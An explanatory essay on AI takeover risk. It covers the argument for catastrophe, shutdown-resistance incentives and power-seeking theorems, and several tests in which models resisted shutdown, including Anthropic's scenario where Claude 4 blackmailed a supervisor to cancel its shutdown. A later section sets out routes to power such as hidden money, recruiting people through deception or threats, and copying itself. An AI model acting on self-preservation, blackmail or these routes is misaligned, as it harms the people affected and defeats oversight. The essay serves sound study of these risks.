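# How a misaligned superintelligent AI might cause a catastrophe

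## What is being asked, and what does the question assume?

Some researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) argue that a system far more capable than people could kill everyone on Earth or permanently take control of the world. The argument reached a wide public in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies. Coxon had spent three years training large models there and at its rival OpenAI, and accused both firms of "gambling with our lives" in a post quoted in Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. Coxon wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade is out. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher who stayed at Anthropic, publicly agreed and put the chance of it happening within ten years at more than 10 per cent.

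Coxon conceded that specific scenarios for how AI would cause a catastrophe are "very difficult to convey", according to *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026), an Associated Press article published by ABC News. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, told the same reporters that the arguments "don't really hold water". Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales, then offered five scenarios in the Australian Human Rights Institute's *How would AI actually kill all humans?*. They are a method that people are not clever enough to foresee, a machine that turns all matter into paperclips, an engineered pandemic, a nuclear war, and social disruption through misinformation. Walsh ordered them from the vaguest to the most precise, and thought this also ordered them from the least to the most probable. The Free Press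 Journal's *Could AI Wipe Out Humanity?* also summarises the five scenarios.

The five serve different purposes. The unforeseeable method is a point about the limits of human foresight. The paperclip machine, which Walsh takes from a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, explains why a system might be indifferent to human survival, but explains little about how it would take control of the planet. The pandemic and the war are ways a system could cause a catastrophe, with no account of why it would. If one of the five seems absurd, that is almost no evidence about whether the others are plausible.

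### Where the idea comes from

The worry is about as old as the computer. The computing pioneer Alan Turing wrote in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers" and that people should "expect the machines to take control". The magazine Asterisk quotes both lines in a survey of AI safety research. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) notes that Turing had Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872) in mind.

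In 1965 Turing's colleague I. J. Good described the mechanism that most later writers started from. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, popularised another name for it, the singularity. Through the 1990s and 2000s Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, worked on how to make such a machine safe, when very few others did. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the argument to many more readers, and in 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published a book named for its conclusion, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

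### Superintelligence, misalignment and loss of control

Good's machine is close to what researchers now call a *superintelligence*, an AI system that greatly outperforms the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Chess programs have beaten the best human players for decades, but they aren't superintelligent because they can only play chess.

A system is *misaligned* if it pursues aims that its developers did not intend. News reports tend to blur this definition by confusing aims with behaviour. The Associated Press article, for example, describes misalignment as models acting without authorisation or evading oversight. Behaviour does not always reveal a system's aims. A program may exceed its permissions because of an ordinary bug, and a misaligned system may obey for years because obedience serves its aims. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose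 AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) separate alignment from control for a similar reason. On their account, a perfectly aligned system stays controllable, but people may also keep control of a misaligned one if the safety measures around it are strong enough.

*Loss of control* has no single agreed threshold. The European Union's Code of Practice for AI developers, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), describes it as people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sets a higher threshold, requiring that systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. If a company could not switch off one of its models for a week, that would probably count as loss of control under the European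 description but not under the report's. Uuk and colleagues cite a graded scheme that covers both, ranging from "deviation", which is minor and easy to interrupt, through "bounded" loss of control, which is severe but still possible to interrupt, to "strict" loss of control, which is severe and persistent.

Loss of control can also be active or passive. In *active* loss of control, as *International AI Safety Report* (2025) uses the term, AI systems behave in ways that undermine human control. In *passive* loss of control, people delegate important decisions to systems that are too opaque, complex or fast for anyone to oversee properly. A ministry that has let software allocate its budget for twenty years, and no longer employs anyone who could do the job, has gone some way towards passive loss of control, even though the software never resisted human control. Researchers have given most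 of their attention to active cases that nobody intended, though *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) counts both active and passive cases as loss of control.

### Three endpoints

In conversation, people tend to call all of this "doom". Some mean literal extinction, as Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society. So two people who both put the chance of doom at "10 per cent" may be estimating the likelihood of different outcomes.

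*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes three endpoints. *Extinction* means that every human has died. *Irreversible collapse of civilisation* means that humanity has permanently lost the capacity to preserve or restore a viable civilisation, although people may still be alive. *Permanent disempowerment* means that humanity has lost meaningful influence over its long-term future and has no realistic way to regain it, though people could still live in material comfort. The endpoints can overlap, but avoiding one does not guarantee avoiding the others. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* notes that even an irreversible loss of control need not end in extinction.

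All three are much harder to reach than a terrible disaster. A catastrophe that killed nine people in ten would still leave more than 800 million survivors. They would be scattered and living in very different circumstances, and some of them would adapt. Anyone who argues that AI would cause extinction has to explain why no survivors would adapt. Routes that pass through a disaster involve several steps, and each step needs its own evidence. Sienicki and Sienicki list them: hazardous AI activity has real effects in the world, the effects spread widely, attempts to intervene fail, a catastrophe on the scale of civilisation follows, and then preservation and recovery fail as well.

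If an AI system blacked out a large country for a month, that would be excellent evidence for the first step and some evidence for the second. It would be almost no evidence about whether the survivors of a global catastrophe could feed themselves and rebuild. It might reasonably raise someone's estimate of the chance of extinction, since it confirms one stage on the way there, but the remaining stages would still need their own evidence. For this reason, a team at RAND, an American research institute, set the bar at "a complete wipeout of our species", as one of its members wrote in Scientific American.

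Permanent disempowerment could happen without a disaster. Authority could pass to AI systems and people could gradually lose their ability to influence events, until they no longer have the means to reverse the arrangement. Anyone arguing for this scenario has to show that the loss would be permanent, since many institutions delegate heavily to machines and could still take the work back.

### Five claims that can be doubted separately

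The full argument for a catastrophe caused by a misaligned superintelligence rests on five claims:

1. Developers build such a system.
2. Its aims differ from the ones they intended.
3. It acts against people in pursuit of those aims.
4. It has a route to great harm: a chain of causes that leads from its actions to a catastrophe.
5. People fail to stop it.

AI Impacts, a research group, similarly divides the argument into the claims that capable systems with goals will exist, that their abilities will let them take control, and that their goals will differ from what humans want. Neither list includes hatred. A system pursuing a badly specified objective can do great harm without having any feelings about people.

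Because all five claims must be true, the probability of the whole chain is found by multiplying the probability of each claim, given that the ones before it are true. If each probability is 80 per cent, the result is about 33 per cent. If each is 50 per cent, it is about 3 per cent. Hubinger's 10 per cent corresponds to roughly 63 per cent for each claim. The condition that the earlier claims are true matters because the more capable the system in claim 1 is, the easier it is to believe claims 4 and 5. The calculation covers only one chain. It excludes people using AI as a weapon, and also passive loss of control, which does not need claim 3.

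Claim 1 is not yet true. No system is superintelligent across all domains, though Walsh acknowledges that AI has solved one of the most famous problems in mathematics. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task the model completes about half the time, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published by METR in November 2026, reports that the abilities most useful for AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure. METR's original chart showed the length of task doubling every four months. The November update adds much longer tasks, and some abilities are still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable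 Tasks* (2026). The figure for any single model is rough because test suites contain few very long tasks. For one model early in the year, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an estimate of about 12 hours, with a plausible range of 5 to 66. Models do much worse on tasks where success is a matter of judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR asked them to design new evaluations and its staff considered none of the results useful, and that the models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

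Forecasters disagree about how long that will remain so. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) start from a METR estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of AI's contribution. They expect that in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows the work, an AI will be so good at research that a company would rather lose its human researchers than lose the AI. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) replies with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80 per cent success rate, time horizons projected from benchmarks were 33 times longer than the one OpenAI found in its own work, and 41 times longer than Google's. This serious discrepancy is evidence against treating a time horizon as the length of job that one can simply hand over to an AI. It is weaker evidence against the trend, since a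 large constant gap would only delay the same outcome, though Naam also finds that the gap is widening.

Claim 1 may also be stronger than the argument requires. According to Asterisk, researchers at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, thought AI systems no cleverer than people could seize power if they outnumbered humans, worked faster and ran much of the economy.

One reason to take claim 2 seriously is how companies train their models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards answers that get high ratings. But raters reward what looks right to them. Asterisk repeats an example from Ajeya Cotra in which the Catholic Church trains an AI around 1500 and gives low ratings to the correct answer that the Earth goes round the Sun. A model trained this way may learn to please its raters even though its developers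 wanted it to be truthful. Many researchers at AI companies nonetheless expected existing methods to be roughly good enough, with errors that would be obvious and easy to correct, while Yudkowsky expected nearly the opposite.

What follows is mainly about claims 3, 4 and 5. Doubts about them have little to do with forecasts of AI progress, and someone who accepts the first two claims can still reject the conclusion. Wrong aims alone do not bring a system into conflict with people, so the argument usually adds instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals have reasons to seek the same means, such as resources and continued operation. Sienicki and Sienicki accept that this could happen but deny that every capable system must behave this way. Against claim 4, Walsh objects that the paperclip story "confuses intelligence with power", since a machine trying to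 cover the planet with factories would need planning permission and would face lawsuits and protesters in front of the bulldozers. This objection is strongest against a machine that operates openly and waits for approval. Claim 5 requires that evaluators miss the danger, containment fails, and government action and emergency measures all come too late.

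## Why might an AI system resist being shut down, and has any done so?

For almost twenty years, some researchers have argued that a capable AI system would have a reason to resist being shut down, whatever its goal. This is their answer to the common objection that people would simply switch a dangerous system off. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that even AI systems with harmless goals will behave harmfully unless people design them carefully. The "drives" are tendencies that Omohundro expected in any sufficiently advanced system "unless explicitly counteracted".

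### Why almost any goal gives a reason to stay on

Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* divides Bostrom's version of the argument into two theses. The *orthogonality thesis* holds that intelligence places no limit on what an agent might want, so a superintelligence could care only about calculating the digits of pi. The *instrumental convergence thesis* makes such an agent a little more predictable. Bostrom expects it to seek certain means whatever its final goal: its own survival, the preservation of its current goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. *Instrumental Convergence*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares this to driving. Drivers have many destinations, but almost all of them need to stop for fuel at some point.

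Applied to shutdown, the argument has four steps:

1. A system has a goal and picks the actions that best advance it.
2. A system that is off cannot act, so it usually makes less progress towards the goal.
3. Staying on is therefore useful for almost any goal.
4. A system that can work this out, and can do something about it, has a reason to prevent its own shutdown.

None of these steps requires the AI to feel fear or hatred, or to be conscious. A chess program, for example, protects its queen because checkmate is harder without one. But step 4 shows only that the AI has a reason to resist being shut down, and other reasons may outweigh it.

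### A worked example

Suppose an agent gains V if it finishes its task and nothing if it doesn't. There is a probability p that people will shut it down first. It can prevent this at a cost of c, in the same units as V. If the agent leaves the switch alone, it can expect (1 − p)V. If it prevents shutdown, it gets V − c. Resisting is the better choice when V − c is greater than (1 − p)V, which simplifies to:

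pV > c

If V is 100, p is 10 per cent and c is 5, leaving the switch alone is worth 90 and resisting is worth 95, so the agent resists. If c rises to 15, resisting is worth 85, so the agent leaves the switch alone.

A longer task raises p, the chance that the agent is shut down before it finishes. If the chance of shutdown is 1 per cent in each hour, an agent with a one-hour task expects to lose only 1 unit to shutdown, well below the 5 units it would lose by resisting. Resisting becomes worthwhile at a task length between five and six hours. For a 40-hour task, the chance of shutdown is about 33 per cent, and the agent would give up to 33 units to prevent it.

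A bounded goal limits V. Gallow imagines a superintelligence whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible. Hoarding resources or developing new technology would only delay the milk. For an agent that values every further quart without limit, V might instead be a million. Avoiding even a one in 100,000 chance of shutdown would then be worth 10 to it, twice what it would lose by resisting. But a bounded goal is not enough by itself, because the milk carrier also has a reason to block the switch if it would lose almost nothing by doing so.

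The remaining term, c, matters a great deal. It includes the effort and delay of resisting, the risk of punishment, and damage to anything else the agent cares about. People often assume that c would be small for a superintelligence. Gallow objects that something is a drawback for an agent only if the agent doesn't want it, so anyone who assumes c is small is assuming something about the agent's desires. The objection is right about part of c. Greater ability would reduce the effort of resisting, but it wouldn't make an agent that minds defying people mind it any less.

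Ability also affects the chance that resistance succeeds. If an attempt works with probability q, the condition becomes qpV > c. With q at 20 per cent, the agent in the first example expects to gain only 2 units by resisting, which is less than c, so it leaves the switch alone. A weak system may therefore obey only because it would probably fail, and its obedience is poor evidence of how a stronger system with the same goals would behave. Whether switching a system off would work in practice is a separate question that depends on where the system runs and who relies on it.

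### Valuing deference

If the agent also gains D by letting people shut it down, it resists only when p(V − D) > c. With D at 60, the original agent expects to gain 4 units by resisting and lose 5, so it complies. With D at 100, it values shutdown as much as finishing its task, so it will give up nothing to avoid being shut down.

An agent that values being shut down more than staying on has a reason to get itself switched off. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer) discusses whether it might be a good idea to make shutdown an AI system's primary goal. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) defends a similar proposal. The main objection, which Soares and colleagues raised in 2015, is that such an agent would have an incentive to manipulate people into switching it off. Goldstein and Robinson think this problem is not so serious.

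The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proved a more general result, which *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (David Thorstad, 2026) explains and criticises. Thornley makes six assumptions about how an agent chooses, including that it doesn't care whether it has tampered with its shutdown button, apart from the consequences. Under these assumptions, an agent that prefers what it expects to happen if the button isn't pressed will reliably prevent it from being pressed, while an agent with the opposite preference will press it itself. An agent will leave the button alone only if it is close to exactly indifferent between the two outcomes, and that is difficult to train.

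Thorstad, also a philosopher, replies that Thornley's theorem leaves out how being asked to shut down can affect an agent's choice. Thorstad's dog wants to eat what it picks up on a walk, but drops it when told to. A request to shut down also gives the agent information, because people seldom make an urgent request without a reason. Suppose the request persuades the agent in the example that carrying on has a 20 per cent chance of ending in a disaster it values at −500. Carrying on is now worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 500, or −20, so the agent would rather be shut down.

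This works only if the agent believes the warning and wants to avoid the disaster. Thorstad accepts that someone could assume the agent doesn't care about human preferences, but wants an argument for that assumption. This is a fair demand, and it returns the dispute to claim 2. A slightly misaligned system would probably heed an urgent warning, but one indifferent to people would treat the warning as an obstacle.

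Another approach is to remove the preference for a longer life. In 2026 experiments that Thorstad describes, Cullen and colleagues trained simple agents to collect coins on a small grid where pressing a button made the game last longer. The agents learned to choose roughly at random between short and long games, and to collect nearly as many coins as possible in the time they had. But such an agent misses out on coins whenever it chooses a short game and a longer one would have offered more. Thorstad calls this kind of loss a "safety tax" and points out that it has no upper limit, since one can always add more coins to the longer game.

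### What the power-seeking theorems prove

The worked example starts from an agent with a known goal. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) examines what follows when the goal is unknown. It uses a standard model called a Markov decision process, in which an agent moves between a fixed set of states and each state has a reward. A *policy* is a rule for what to do in every state, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible.

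In a simplified case, an agent must settle permanently in one of three states: switched off, in room A or in room B. Each state has a different reward, 1, 2 or 3, but nobody knows how the rewards are arranged. Being off has the highest reward in two of the six possible arrangements, and in the other four an optimal agent avoids shutdown. With a thousand states, including off, and a different reward for each, being off is best in only one of every thousand arrangements.

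Turner and colleagues generalise this count. They take any reward function, consider every way of shuffling its rewards among the states, and ask which action is optimal in each version. If the possibilities that follow one action include a copy of all those that follow another, then, under some conditions on the layout of the environment, the first action is optimal in at least as many versions as the second. They also prove that agents which maximise their long-run average reward tend not to settle permanently in any given state. Shutdown is a single state that the agent can never leave, so avoiding it is optimal in most versions. In the video game Pac-Man, staying alive is optimal under most reward functions, including ones unlike the game's own scoring.

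Here, "power" means roughly the best result an agent can achieve from a given state, averaged over many possible goals. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in the off state has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw, while an agent that can choose which of two states to stay in has a power of 2/3, the average of the better of two. This definition doesn't involve power over people. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents would gather resources at the expense of others, but they don't prove it, and they say that they do not yet formally understand when power-seeking disempowers anyone else.

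The proofs concern optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can fully observe. Most real tasks are only partly observable, and trained systems are rarely optimal, though Turner and colleagues expect their main conclusions to carry over. "Most" in the proofs counts every shuffle equally, but developers do not pick shuffles at random, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. *The Veto Variable* (2026) adds that Turner has since argued that trained policies do not optimise reward. The paper also says it is an open question whether today's leading systems represent shutdown as undesirable at all.

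In 2023, Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar tried to make the theorems more applicable to trained systems. As Thorstad explains their model, training determines an agent's rewards only for situations it met in training, and every reward function that fits the training is equally likely. In a new situation with many alternatives to shutdown, the agent would get more reward by staying on under most of those functions.

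Thorstad answers that learning doesn't work like this. A person who has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes doesn't need a separate lesson about albino snakes, and current models also carry what they learn into unfamiliar cases. This is a strong objection to treating all the reward functions as equally likely, but it doesn't show which lesson a model will carry over. A system trained mainly to finish tasks might carry over a tendency to finish them.

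### What the critics dispute, and what survives

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) objects that the theorems assume almost nothing about the people who design AI systems. Thorstad argues that the important question is how a system will behave given its designers' choices, and that a proof that many reward functions are bad shows only that designers should use some judgement. Thorstad also argues that the models describe a "wise fool", an agent clever enough to disempower humanity but with a mind simple enough for basic reinforcement learning to describe.

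Thorstad (2026) raises the most damaging objection to the counting method in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. He replaces the single off state with Dreamland, a large network of states in which the agent does nothing but count sheep and which it can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Perhaps agents would go, which would make Dreamland an easy solution to the shutdown problem. More plausibly, a sophisticated agent would notice that the sheep-counting states are all much the same and value them alike, but then the number of states isn't a good guide to its behaviour anywhere. The objection doesn't affect the inequality pV > c, which starts from what a particular agent values and doesn't depend on counting states.

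Thorstad's other main point is that an agent can find power useful without being willing to do anything to get it. Money would help with many of Thorstad's goals, but it doesn't follow that Thorstad would rob a bank, even with no chance of getting caught. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne say something similar about countries, which may seek power without destroying every competitor because they place at least a modest value on the welfare of foreigners. An argument that power-seeking would lead to catastrophe therefore has to show that the agent wants power enough to accept the ruin of everyone else.

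In an older theorem, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares model a universe divided into regions. An agent that doesn't care about a region will strip it of resources whenever this yields a net gain elsewhere. An agent that cares about the region up to some limit will still strip it if the gain elsewhere exceeds that limit. Thorstad finds this plausible but unsurprising, and compares it to his own indifference to the coffee beans he grinds every morning. Designers could also give the region where people live a high weight. Yudkowsky and Soares would agree with the coffee bean comparison, since they too think the danger comes from indifference rather than malice. They disagree with Thorstad about how likely anyone is to build an indifferent system.

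Gallow's criticism is different because Gallow grants Bostrom the premise, which many people would reject, that a superintelligence's desires are a random draw from all possible desires. Gallow then asks what such an agent would probably do. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve various ends, but trying to become one would take up time that Gallow values more than the money. So a rational agent won't necessarily pursue something just because it would be useful.

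In a one-off choice between two actions, an agent with random desires is equally likely to prefer either, whatever they are. With three or more actions, some small biases appear. In one of Gallow's illustrations, with three actions that leave different amounts to chance, the agent has a 38 per cent chance of choosing the most predictable and a 29 per cent chance of choosing the least. Gallow finds three biases: towards leaving less to chance, towards preserving one's present desires, and towards having more choices later. None of these is a bias towards survival or acquiring resources. Keeping a highly disruptive agent alive may even leave more to chance than ending its life.

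Two of these biases conflict when an agent considers acquiring power, since power tends to offer more choices but also makes the future less predictable. Gallow has "no idea" which would outweigh the other. Southan, Ward and Semler dispute the remaining bias in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, arguing that rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

The random draw is also the weakest part of Gallow's analysis as a guide to real systems, because companies train systems to complete tasks, including increasingly long ones. A system that stopped at every obstacle would score badly, so training favours dealing with obstacles, and shutdown is an obstacle to finishing a task. But companies can also train systems to defer to humans, which can support a more optimistic view.

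*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues that there is some truth in the instrumental convergence thesis. Power is a convergent goal under several precise definitions, though to different degrees. In many situations, however, none of an agent's options gives it clearly more power than the others, so the thesis doesn't predict what the agent will do.

An agent still has a good reason to prevent its shutdown if it has a long-term or open-ended goal, an easy way to resist and little concern for what people want. Neither Thorstad nor Gallow rules out such agents, though the theorems do not show that they are likely.

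### Shutdown tests on language models

In the best-known test of whether existing AI systems resist shutdown, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, gave thirteen leading models a series of maths problems. Partway through, each model received a notice that requesting the next problem would trigger a script that shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it went on to answer later problems. Thorstad reports that OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted between 88 and 95 per cent of the time.

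At that stage nobody had told the models to allow the shutdown. When they were told to comply, resistance fell to 2 per cent for o3 and to zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67 per cent of the time when told to accept shutdown even if it interrupted the task. Its rate fell to 2 per cent only when it was told that shutdown took priority over "literally any other instruction".

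Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), researchers at Google DeepMind, suspected that the models were confused about which instruction took priority. In *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, they built several versions of a similar test and ran Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times on each.

| Version of the test | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| No advance warning about shutdown | 7% |
| Advance warning, with an instruction to comply | 84% |
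| Shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, but the model will also be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| No advance warning, and shutdown comes only after the task | 100% |

Any action except immediately triggering the shutdown counted as non-compliance, including an attempt to save answers or hand them in early. Gemini's 7 per cent compliance rate therefore does not mean that it resisted in the other 93 per cent of runs. Palisade counted only successful resistance, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable. The priority instruction also told Gemini to keep requesting tasks, because the model had sometimes treated doing nothing as the way to comply. Under both priority versions, o3 and OpenAI's o4-mini also complied every time, in 500 runs each. A thousand runs without a failure suggest a true failure rate below about 0.3 per cent, but only for that wording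 in that setting.

The last two rows of the table are the most informative. If Gemini had a strong drive to survive, the threat of being wiped should have made it resist. And when shutdown no longer interfered with the task, it stopped resisting, even though the original instructions hadn't changed. Rajamanoharan and Nanda conclude that ambiguous instructions explain the behaviour better than a survival drive, though they don't rule out a mild preference for staying on.

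They also tried Palisade's clarified instructions and found them less effective than their own. They take this as further evidence that models are very sensitive to wording. That seems right, but it is only partly reassuring, because the people who deploy a system won't always find wording that works.

Another difficulty is that Gemini's written reasoning sometimes considered whether the shutdown notice was part of the challenge. It did so in a third of the non-compliant runs without a warning, and in 89 per cent of the smaller number with one. Rajamanoharan and Nanda compare the situation to an escape room where a voice announces that taking the key will end the game early, and the player naturally assumes that this is part of the puzzle. A model could also comply because it suspects a test, which would distort the results in the other direction.

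The results of an experiment at Anthropic are harder to attribute to unclear instructions. A team that included Hubinger gave the company's Claude 4 model access to fictional emails. According to Thorstad, the emails revealed that a supervisor planned to shut the model down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. Claude threatened to expose the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. In another version, the researchers gave models no explicit goal and said that the replacement system had the same priorities, but most models still resorted to blackmail. The researchers suspected that the causes were a combination of some desire for self-preservation, bad reasoning about what was good for the company, and distrust of the story.

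### Resisting in a test and having a lasting aim to survive

An AI system with a lasting aim to survive would resist shutdown across unrelated tasks, even when no task depended on its staying on and despite clear instructions to allow shutdown. By this standard, the maths tests provide almost no evidence of such an aim in Gemini, o3 or o4-mini. The evidence for Grok 4 is less clear, because it kept resisting under fairly explicit instructions, but its task was still unfinished each time. The blackmail experiment comes closest to meeting the standard, because some models acted to prevent their replacement when no task required it. Uuk and colleagues, whose review covers systems up to mid-2025, rate the evidence for self-preservation as "weakly plausible".

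In the discussion beneath the DeepMind post, one of the researchers distinguished "narrow" instrumental convergence, in which a model avoids shutdown because it would interrupt the task at hand, from a "general" tendency to preserve itself whatever the task. On this view, the maths test shows only the narrow kind, which developers can deal with by telling a model that obedience comes first. A critic replied that the narrow kind was always the worry, because a system doesn't need a permanent wish to survive if it can work out for each new goal that staying on would help. The critic added that nobody can list in advance every harmful action that might turn out to be useful.

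They disagree about whether people will be able to give a very capable system its goals and limits in plain language and have it respect both. If people can, an instruction that worked a thousand times out of a thousand is an encouraging sign. If training gives a system aims that its instructions cannot override, the result is weak evidence of how it would behave. The maths tests cannot settle this, because the only goal at stake was one that the researchers had assigned in the prompt. Thorstad also notes that no model in Palisade's test would have caused significant harm by carrying on. A model that ignores a shutdown notice to finish some sums might still stop if someone told it that carrying on would kill people, but the test does not show whether it would.

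## How could software gain power over the physical world, and could people stop it?

An AI system with a reason to resist people also needs the means to do it. Much human power has little to do with bodies, which weakens the common objection that a program doesn't have one. A finance minister or a general gets things done mainly by sending messages that other people act on, and more and more machines act on messages too. Sienicki and Sienicki note that a model that only writes text has fewer direct means of action than one connected to tools, but can still have a lot of influence if people or software act on what it writes.

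Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, gave a well-known version of this reply in the 2022 Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. He asks readers to imagine a vast and fast-growing population of highly skilled humans on another planet, trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. Most people would find that alarming, so the lack of a body can't be a complete defence. But the thought experiment starts with attackers who are already numerous and whose connection nobody can cut. Whether an AI system could reach that position depends on what it could gain from money, human helpers, copies of itself, research and machines.

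### Where the power could come from

AI systems already do work that people pay for. *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*, published in 2025 by the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that an hour's worth of debugging costs $50 to $100 from a software engineer and $1 to $10 from OpenAI's GPT-5. But the payment goes to whoever runs the model. To have its own money, a system would need customers and accounts that its owners didn't know about, and its ability to get them is an assumption. Karnofsky suggests financial trading as another source of income, though he says it is hard to know how quickly it would make money. Trading profits tend to shrink as more traders adopt the same strategy, so a million copies of a successful trader would not earn a million times as much as one.

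There is better evidence that AI has the technical skill to steal. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test in which a model that anyone can download broke into six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. Taking a large sum and spending it without being caught is a different problem, and many human thieves fail at it.

A system with money could hire people. Karnofsky also expects it to recruit them through deception, threats and honest promises of better treatment once the AIs are in charge. The recruits could rent servers and buy property in their own names, which would give the AIs a base that officially belonged to a human. People already do paid work for strangers they know only online, and Anthropic's experiment with fictional emails showed that some models will at least attempt blackmail. But no one has shown that a large conspiracy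 would stay secret. If each of 100 accomplices had a 1 per cent chance of going to the police in a given year, the chance that at least one would do so would be 63 per cent. Helpers who did not know they were working for an AI would have less to report, but they would be less useful for tasks that looked suspicious. No one knows how much more persuasive than a skilled human such a system could become.

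Of an AI's advantages, copying is the least like anything people can do. A new human expert takes decades to raise and train, while a trained model can run wherever someone has its files and enough suitable hardware. The main uncertainties in Karnofsky's argument are how many copies could run and whether they would work together.

A misaligned AI could also gain power through research. If it made discoveries faster than people do, it could design better weapons or find ways to run more copies of itself on the same computers. In October 2026, however, Epoch AI answered "not yet" to the question of whether AI could automate AI research. According to a report summarised in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, even millions of automated researchers might not produce runaway progress soon, because they cannot do all of the work in parallel. For example, if steps that have to wait for earlier results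 take up a tenth of a research programme's time, adding researchers could make the programme at most ten times faster, even if they finished everything else instantly. Faster thinking would shorten some of those steps, but it would not speed up a cell culture that takes a week to grow.

Software has already destroyed some machines. The Stuxnet worm, discovered in 2010, damaged uranium centrifuges in Iran while showing their operators normal readings. Its makers had detailed knowledge of one kind of plant and only needed to break it. Taking over many kinds of machine and keeping them working is harder. Karnofsky argues that AIs might not have to take them over, because people will put AI in charge of cars, robots and military drones for profit or military advantage. This is a forecast, and people could choose not to do so.

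### Defeat by numbers

Karnofsky thinks AI could be dangerous without being clever enough to out-plan humanity and invent overwhelming weapons, which is what earlier writers had mostly imagined. He assumes a system that can do anything a person working remotely can do, but no better. He also assumes, for the sake of argument, that copies of this system want to overthrow humanity, and asks only whether they could.

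Training a model takes far more computing than running it. The calculation divides the computing used in training by the amount one copy needs for a year, which gives the number of copies that could run for that long. Suppose, for example, that training needs 10³⁰ operations and a copy needs 10¹⁴ operations a second to work at human speed. A year has about 3 × 10⁷ seconds, so each copy uses about 3 × 10²¹ operations a year, and the computing used for training could run more than 300 million copies for a year. Karnofsky took his inputs from a report by Ajeya Cotra and assumed that the system would arrive around 2036. He got "several hundred million" copies, which is over a thousand times the staff of Google and 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more computers and look for ways to run more efficiently, and he thinks they might soon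 number billions.

The number of copies depends heavily on how much computing each one needs. If each needs 10¹⁵ operations a second, a figure often used for the human brain, the 300 million copies in the example become 30 million. Epoch AI's 2025 estimate is instead based on how much text models produce, measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It assumes that GPT-5 produced about 19 trillion tokens a day. A person thinking at 380 words a minute for eight hours uses about 240,000 tokens, so by this measure GPT-5 equals 80 million people. But on METR's software tasks, GPT-5 used between 800,000 and 8 million tokens to do a working day's worth of human work, which gives between 2.4 million and 24 million people. Epoch AI combined the two approaches into a central estimate of 7 million. Dividing OpenAI's computing by the amount a brain needs would have given only 100,000.

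Later estimates cover more hardware. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) is based on projected shipments of the memory that AI chips need, and *The Epoch Brief* (Stewart, 2026) gives the upper bound from the same research. The *Compute Forecast* from AI 2027, a scenario published in 2025, is instead about what a single leading company might do.

| Estimate | Number of AI workers | Hardware and model |
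|---|---|---|
| Cold Takes | Several hundred million | Computing used to train one human-level system, around 2036 |
| Epoch AI | 7 million (range 400,000 to 300 million) | OpenAI's computers in 2025, running GPT-5 |
| AI 2027 | 1 million, each thinking 50 times faster than a human | 6 per cent of a leading company's computing at the end of 2027 |
| Li and Bye | Tens to hundreds of millions | About two years' output of AI chips, running the best models of 2026 |
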